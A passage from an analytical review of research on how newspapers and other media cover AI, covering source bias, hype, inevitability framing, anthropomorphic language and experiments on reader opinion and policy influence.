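Invested sources appear in 167 of the 208 articles, or about 80%, and are the only sources in a quarter of the sample. Activists appear in only eight articles, seven of which emphasise costs. Politicians and officials appear in 35, and 63% of those articles lean towards costs, although earlier research had found government sources more favourable to AI.

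The gap between 71% and 12% is far too large for a few odd articles to explain, but it doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone. The subject of a story may determine both. A reporter covering the launch of a translation app will call the company that made it and describe what the app does, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call the arrested man's lawyer. Even if they swapped sources, the first story might still be favourable and the second critical. An editor who wants an enthusiastic feature may also choose enthusiastic people to quote.

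The type of article could matter as well. The sample includes opinion pieces, and the group without invested sources includes articles that quote nobody. An opinion piece attacking AI hype could fall into this group because of its genre. To isolate the effect of sources, researchers could compare several reports of the same product launch, or give journalists different people to interview and ask them to write about the same product.

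Articles that quoted only invested sources could still be critical. Costs dominated in 21% of them, and a close reading found that the journalists had added their own criticism. The share was 38% in the New York Times but only 7% in the Wall Street Journal. These percentages rest on small numbers, as there were only 52 such articles across the three papers. *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology* (2026), Corvinus University of Budapest's press release about the study, names the New York Times as the most critical paper. The Times was the most likely to challenge invested sources in this way, but by the study's figures the Washington Post was more critical overall.

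*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), lists recurring faults for reporters to avoid. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduces the list, examines a New York Times feature from outside the sample. The feature, published in December 2019, was about Bakpax, a product for schools that closed in May 2022. The reporter relied almost entirely on company spokespeople, borrowed from publicity material and played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running.

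Kapoor and Narayanan looked at more than 50 articles from five outlets but don't report how common each fault was. They use examples to show how relying on a developer can distort a story. Vicsek and colleagues report how often favourable coverage and one-sided sourcing went together. Both studies support a narrower criticism than usual, that a newspaper can avoid extravagant language and still give readers a developer's view of a product.

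### Hopeful forecasts and false ones

Nine in ten articles were mainly about AI in the present, but 41% of all articles compared the present with the future. Most of these predicted improvement in at least some respects. The figures for the separate papers imply that about 28% of all articles, or roughly two in three of those that made a comparison, predicted a better future. Articles that quoted only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict a better future as articles that quoted only other people.

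This hope appeared alongside criticism of current products. Among articles that dealt only with the present, drawbacks led benefits by 48% to 39%, while articles that looked ahead were more favourable. A journalist could report that today's system makes too many mistakes and add that the next version should be better. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that the heavy focus on the present may shape expectations, because readers who see only current limits may assume that little will change. They didn't survey readers, so this is a hypothesis.

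A code for hype records how excited an article's language is. It can't show whether a forecast was wrong, because an article's claims can be true or false whatever its tone. Kapoor and Narayanan's list has separate entries for hyperbole, unjustified claims about future progress and false claims about what a tool can already do.

The years since 2022 show why the distinction matters. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked AI models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and reports that AI, alone or with mathematicians, has since solved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

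The sceptical articles of 2022 were still accurate where they described the systems of the day as erratic. The forecast in some of them, that readers should expect only slow, small changes, was badly wrong in mathematics. Later progress doesn't excuse reporters who printed a company's promise without asking for evidence, since Bakpax still closed and Watson still fell short of what IBM had promised.

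To find out whether newspapers misled readers about the future, researchers would have to record each prediction, who made it and its deadline, and then check whether it came true. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether articles presented the future as better or worse than the present, but didn't follow up individual predictions.

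## Later coverage, readers and policy

Nguyen's counts and close readings use samples that end by mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The samples also provide no direct evidence about readers or laws. Other researchers and some of Nguyen's later work have partly filled both gaps.

### Less hype, but still inevitable

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen argues that reporters tend to follow industry's lead and often accept its claims about what AI can do. Nielsen was then director of the Reuters Institute, which researches journalism. In the institute's 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found very few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies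 found that most described largely positive coverage.

An article about a product launch can still be hostile, so the 60% figure is weaker evidence of uncritical reporting than it looks. Nielsen also acknowledges that most of these studies predate the boom in news about generative AI, software that produces text and images. Early research on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between promise and warnings of danger.

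João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, examined later coverage, from June 2020 to September 2023, in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester, they found less hype than critics of the press had assumed, and many reports of power struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. But all three papers also told a story of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI's impact is unavoidable and only its course is uncertain.

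A critical article can still present AI's spread as inevitable, because whether AI will spread and whether it will do harm are separate questions. An invented example is the headline "AI tutors are coming to every classroom. Is pupils' data safe?" The reporter may interview worried parents, find a security flaw and quote a demand for stricter rules, yet nobody in the article asks whether schools should buy the tutors at all. The headline "School board to vote on AI tutors" leaves that choice open, even if the article is full of praise.

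Warnings can have the same effect. Journalists at all three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. The nuclear comparison makes AI sound dangerous, but it can also suggest that a country must build AI before its rivals do.

A confident forecast isn't determinist if it names a decision that someone could reverse, such as a ministry's agreement to pay for the tutors.

Magalhães concludes that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He grants that these companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. His claim that journalists served company interests goes beyond the evidence, because a study of articles can't show whether companies gained anything from them. His view that calls for resistance deserved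 more space is a judgement about what newspapers owe their readers.

Nielsen and Magalhães therefore disagree more about how critical the coverage is than about whom it helps. Nielsen draws mostly on older studies of many outlets and Magalhães on three prominent newspapers. Both could be right about the coverage they describe, since a newspaper could quote fewer executives and still write as though their plans were settled.

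Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, found a similar assumption in news about military AI. They applied topic modelling and close reading to 836 English-language articles from October 2019 to July 2024 and 826 Spanish-language articles from December 2020 to July 2024. Journalists discussed the technical features of autonomous weapons and how much autonomy "killer robots" should have. Paganoni and Becerra argue that journalists in this debate implicitly accept the development of such weapons as inevitable, because they neglect the political and economic forces behind it.

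The Spanish-language articles suggest another way AI can seem unavoidable. Their reports on regulation usually concerned the European Union or the United States. Paganoni and Becerra cite Sandoval's study of the Argentine press, which suggests that such reporting makes innovation look like something developed countries decide, and so may lower demand for local rules. A reader in Buenos Aires could understand that people choose how to build AI and still feel she has no say in it.

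### How later coverage varied

Paganoni and Becerra found hype in English-language business news. They describe the coverage as full of euphoric language about AI as a revolutionary force, and say much of it relies on press releases and sponsored articles. The Spanish-language sample had no equivalent topics.

The choice of newspapers may explain part of that contrast. The English list includes two financial dailies, the Wall Street Journal and the Australian Financial Review, while the Spanish list has none. Paganoni and Becerra don't say what share of the articles was euphoric, so their result is hard to compare with the scarcity of hype that Vicsek and colleagues found in 2021–22.

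Nguyen's own study of later news, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Nguyen and Wischnewski wanted to know how often journalists write about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as if they had minds. They narrowed the sample in steps:

| Articles | Number | Share of articles about language models |
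|---|---|---|
| All articles about AI | 18,032 | |
| Mainly about language models | 1,631 | 100% |
| Present a model as an agent that does things | 742 | 45.5% |
| Present a model as an agent with a mind | 144 | 8.8% |

"ChatGPT wrote the essay" presents the chatbot as an agent, while "ChatGPT thinks the essay is good" also attributes a mind to it. Such mental language appeared in fewer than one in ten articles about language models, and in 0.8% of all the AI articles. The researchers found no articles that attributed feelings to the models. The use of mental language varied by outlet but not by region. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used it more than expected.

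These figures weaken the complaint that the press routinely presents chatbots as people, but they are less reassuring about milder wording that presents a chatbot as the one acting. Such wording can obscure the role of the company behind the chatbot, even when it doesn't mention a mind. Nguyen and Wischnewski examined 2,188 sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject, and only about 6% explicitly denied that it could act or think.

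The same study found that a "techno-capitalist" frame dominated in every region, but European and North American outlets emphasized risk and ethics more, while Asian outlets gave more space to education, practical uses and industry.

Allaham and colleagues found that the AI harms journalists reported varied by country and, in the United States, by the outlet's political leaning. Their sample contains 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common category overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets covered them much less than outlets in the other four countries. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about these harms, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, meaning people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

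This fits Nguyen and Hekman's warning that centre-right papers might cover AI differently. Such papers might mention risks just as often but focus on different ones. But Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because many were behind paywalls, so their results describe free news sites better than subscription newspapers.

Nguyen argues that people create data risks, so it also matters how journalists assign responsibility. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy. They also found that articles placed responsibility for ethical problems on society more often than on individuals. This fits Nguyen's wish for a political debate about AI, but vaguely blaming "society" can also leave readers with nobody to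 hold to account.

### Similar stories outside the press

Flattering or determinist stories about AI also come from outside journalism. Van Es and Nguyen studied how ChatGPT portrays itself in pictures and text. Over a month, they used two paid accounts to enter prompts such as "Draw an image of yourself", and collected 50 images and 58 texts. They found three recurring themes: human likeness, a futuristic look and social intelligence, which together presented ChatGPT as a friendly assistant.

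Van Es and Nguyen treat these pictures as reflections of the training data and of how OpenAI positions its products, but their prompts can't separate the two influences. The pictures don't show how ChatGPT works. Van Es and Nguyen worry that a friendly image may encourage people to trust a chatbot with personal data or rely on its answers, but they didn't test this by showing the pictures to users. The study is also more about personification than inevitability.

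In *Tool, companion or a catalyst force*, Gutierrez, Nguyen and van Es (2025) studied communities of people who use AI for personal interests and discuss it during livestreams. They chose these communities because most earlier research had studied politicians, technology companies and the media. They found that people mostly discussed practical ways to create content with AI, along with its potential and promise, but often left out ethics and rarely raised governance. So people can talk about AI at length, without a journalist involved, and seldom reach the questions that Nguyen wants the public to ask. The lack of attention to governance isn't surprising in this setting, since someone who joins a livestream to learn how to make better pictures may discuss regulation elsewhere.

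*TikTok's AI Hype*, a study of short videos, addresses inevitability more directly. In its preliminary results, futuristic videos presented AI as inevitable, and other videos presented it as fast-moving and certain to change people's lives. Content farms, which mass-produce cheap videos, made much of the material about AI. News outlets and commentators were most prominent in the educational and critical videos, so news organisations were often among those correcting the hype.

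### What an article does to a reader

Most claims about the effects of AI news assume that articles change what people think. In May 2024, researchers in the United States tested this with about 3,000 adults from an online panel that matched the population on age, gender, education, region and race. They randomly assigned people to three groups, all of which read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group of 1,330 read nothing more, while 829 people also read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 read a 405-word one about its risks.

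The two articles covered the same subjects, including health care, work, public safety and education. On education, for example, the favourable article promised lessons suited to each pupil, while the critical one warned that students might stop learning to write. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's.

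| Question | After the favourable article | After the critical article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation of AI important? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

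A fall of 0.80 in the average is sizeable for a single short article. It is equivalent to four in five people moving down one point and the rest staying where they are. The critical article had at least twice the effect of the favourable one on every question, and it also lowered people's confidence that science solves more problems than it creates. The published text gives identical figures for the second and third questions, which may be a copying error.

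An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used much weaker material. People read one sentence linking AI either to social progress or to a "Pandora's box" of dangers. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among people who saw neither. Pictures of robots and menacing film characters made no difference. A full article seems to persuade more than a single sentence, although the two experiments also took place at different times and used different questions.

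Neither result establishes a lasting effect. In the 2024 experiment, people answered minutes after reading, so someone who had just read about surveillance cameras might rate AI as dangerous but forget the article within days. To test for a lasting change in opinion, researchers would have to question participants again weeks later. They would also need to show some people both articles, because readers of real news come across competing claims.

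The mock articles were also unusually one-sided. In the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, only about a third of articles mentioned just benefits or just drawbacks. The experimenters also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which excludes the skimming common with real news. Because this rule applied only to the two groups with an article, those groups may have been more attentive than the control group from the start.

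Real coverage could also have a larger effect than the experiment suggests, since people may read hundreds of articles about AI over several years. A test of one article can't show whether such effects add up, cancel out or fade.

Evidence on personification is newer. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people who watched a video presenting chatbots as companions credited them with more mental abilities. They found this in an experiment with 470 participants and reproduced it in a second with 604. The result supports the idea that how people talk about chatbots affects how others imagine them. But crediting a chatbot with mental abilities is different from trusting it. In a German experiment with 862 people, an article that described AI in machine-like terms increased trust.

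Nguyen has also begun to study audiences. Utrecht University lists two such papers from 2026, one on how mentalistic and mechanistic language affects users' perceptions and one on how students and educators see generative AI.

### From coverage to parliament

Nguyen suggests that news coverage can gradually lead to law, as journalists report on data risks, the public becomes concerned, and members of parliament eventually take up the issue. One of Nguyen's examples is the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data. Heavy coverage put privacy and manipulation on the public agenda, and Congress called Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to explain the company's practices.

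The example shows that a scandal reported in newspapers can quickly reach a legislature. It is weaker evidence for the full route from coverage to law, since a hearing doesn't necessarily lead to legislation and the misuse of data might have alarmed politicians even with less coverage. Nguyen also noted in 2023 that data risks did not yet seem prominent in election campaigns, or in activism beyond niche movements.

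Allaham and colleagues draw on political research that sets three conditions for an issue to become politicised: people take opposing positions on it, the media cover it heavily, and the public considers it relevant. Newspapers control the amount of coverage but have less control over whether readers care, and Nguyen accepts that many will be uninterested or unmoved. Nguyen also cites Solove, who argues that users already know about privacy risks and weigh them against the benefits each time they go online. If so, raising awareness may change little.

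Policy also influences coverage. Nguyen points out that lawmakers' plans become news, so a rise in stories about regulation may result from political activity. When a government publishes an AI bill, reporters write about it, and the number of articles on governance rises even if no journalist helped bring the bill about. News and social media also influence each other, which makes it harder to say where public concern began.

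The American experiment offers limited support for the idea that coverage changes readers' opinions. The critical article made people rate regulation as more important, but only by 0.21 of a point. The favourable article didn't make regulation seem less important. In another experiment, on AI's environmental effects, favourable information did lower support for regulation. Even a large effect on opinion wouldn't show that opinion changes policy, because it is easy to tell a survey that regulation matters, and politicians may pay more attention to how people vote, what companies lobby for and what their party wants.

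The argument also has implications for the legitimacy of AI governance, meaning whether the public has good reason to accept the rules as fair. If newspapers present AI's arrival as settled, citizens may debate how to adapt to it without debating whether they want it in schools or police stations. Officials could then claim public consent for a choice the public never considered. This is an inference from Nguyen's argument, and none of these studies measured whether people regard AI rules as legitimate or whether news coverage affects that judgement.

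### What newsrooms, companies and regulators could do

Nguyen thinks journalists themselves need critical data literacy, so training is an obvious first step. Nguyen also thinks individual technology reporters are already well equipped, but that researchers need to study the rest of the profession further. A course could teach a local reporter to ask who supplied a council's fraud-detection software, how often it wrongly flags people and how they can appeal. It would help less if the reporter has only an hour to rewrite a press release.

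The findings on sources with a stake in AI give editors a reason to quote people other than a product's developers, and Allaham and colleagues suggest that activists, academics, civilians and non-governmental organisations can enrich the debate. But counting sources by profession doesn't show whether coverage includes independent assessment. In ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024, scientists appeared almost as often as entrepreneurs in articles about text-generating AI, yet independent assessments of how the technology worked were scarce.

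Nguyen doesn't expect journalism to do all the work, and asks every organisation that handles data to answer four questions in plain language:

- Which data risks apply to its products or services?
- Who is most likely to be affected?
- What is it doing to reduce the risks?
- How can it explain them to different groups of people?

A bank that uses software to assess loan applications might explain which records the software uses, which applicants it is more likely to reject wrongly, and how to ask for a human review. Nguyen expects this openness to build trust and critical data literacy.

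Nguyen suggests that regulators consider how to hold organisations accountable. This matters because the organisation that creates a risk would also be describing it. A bank could publish a friendly, readable notice that leaves out its error rates, and customers might trust the bank more without being any safer. Regulators could require specific figures and check them, but Nguyen does not say what the rules should contain or who should enforce them.
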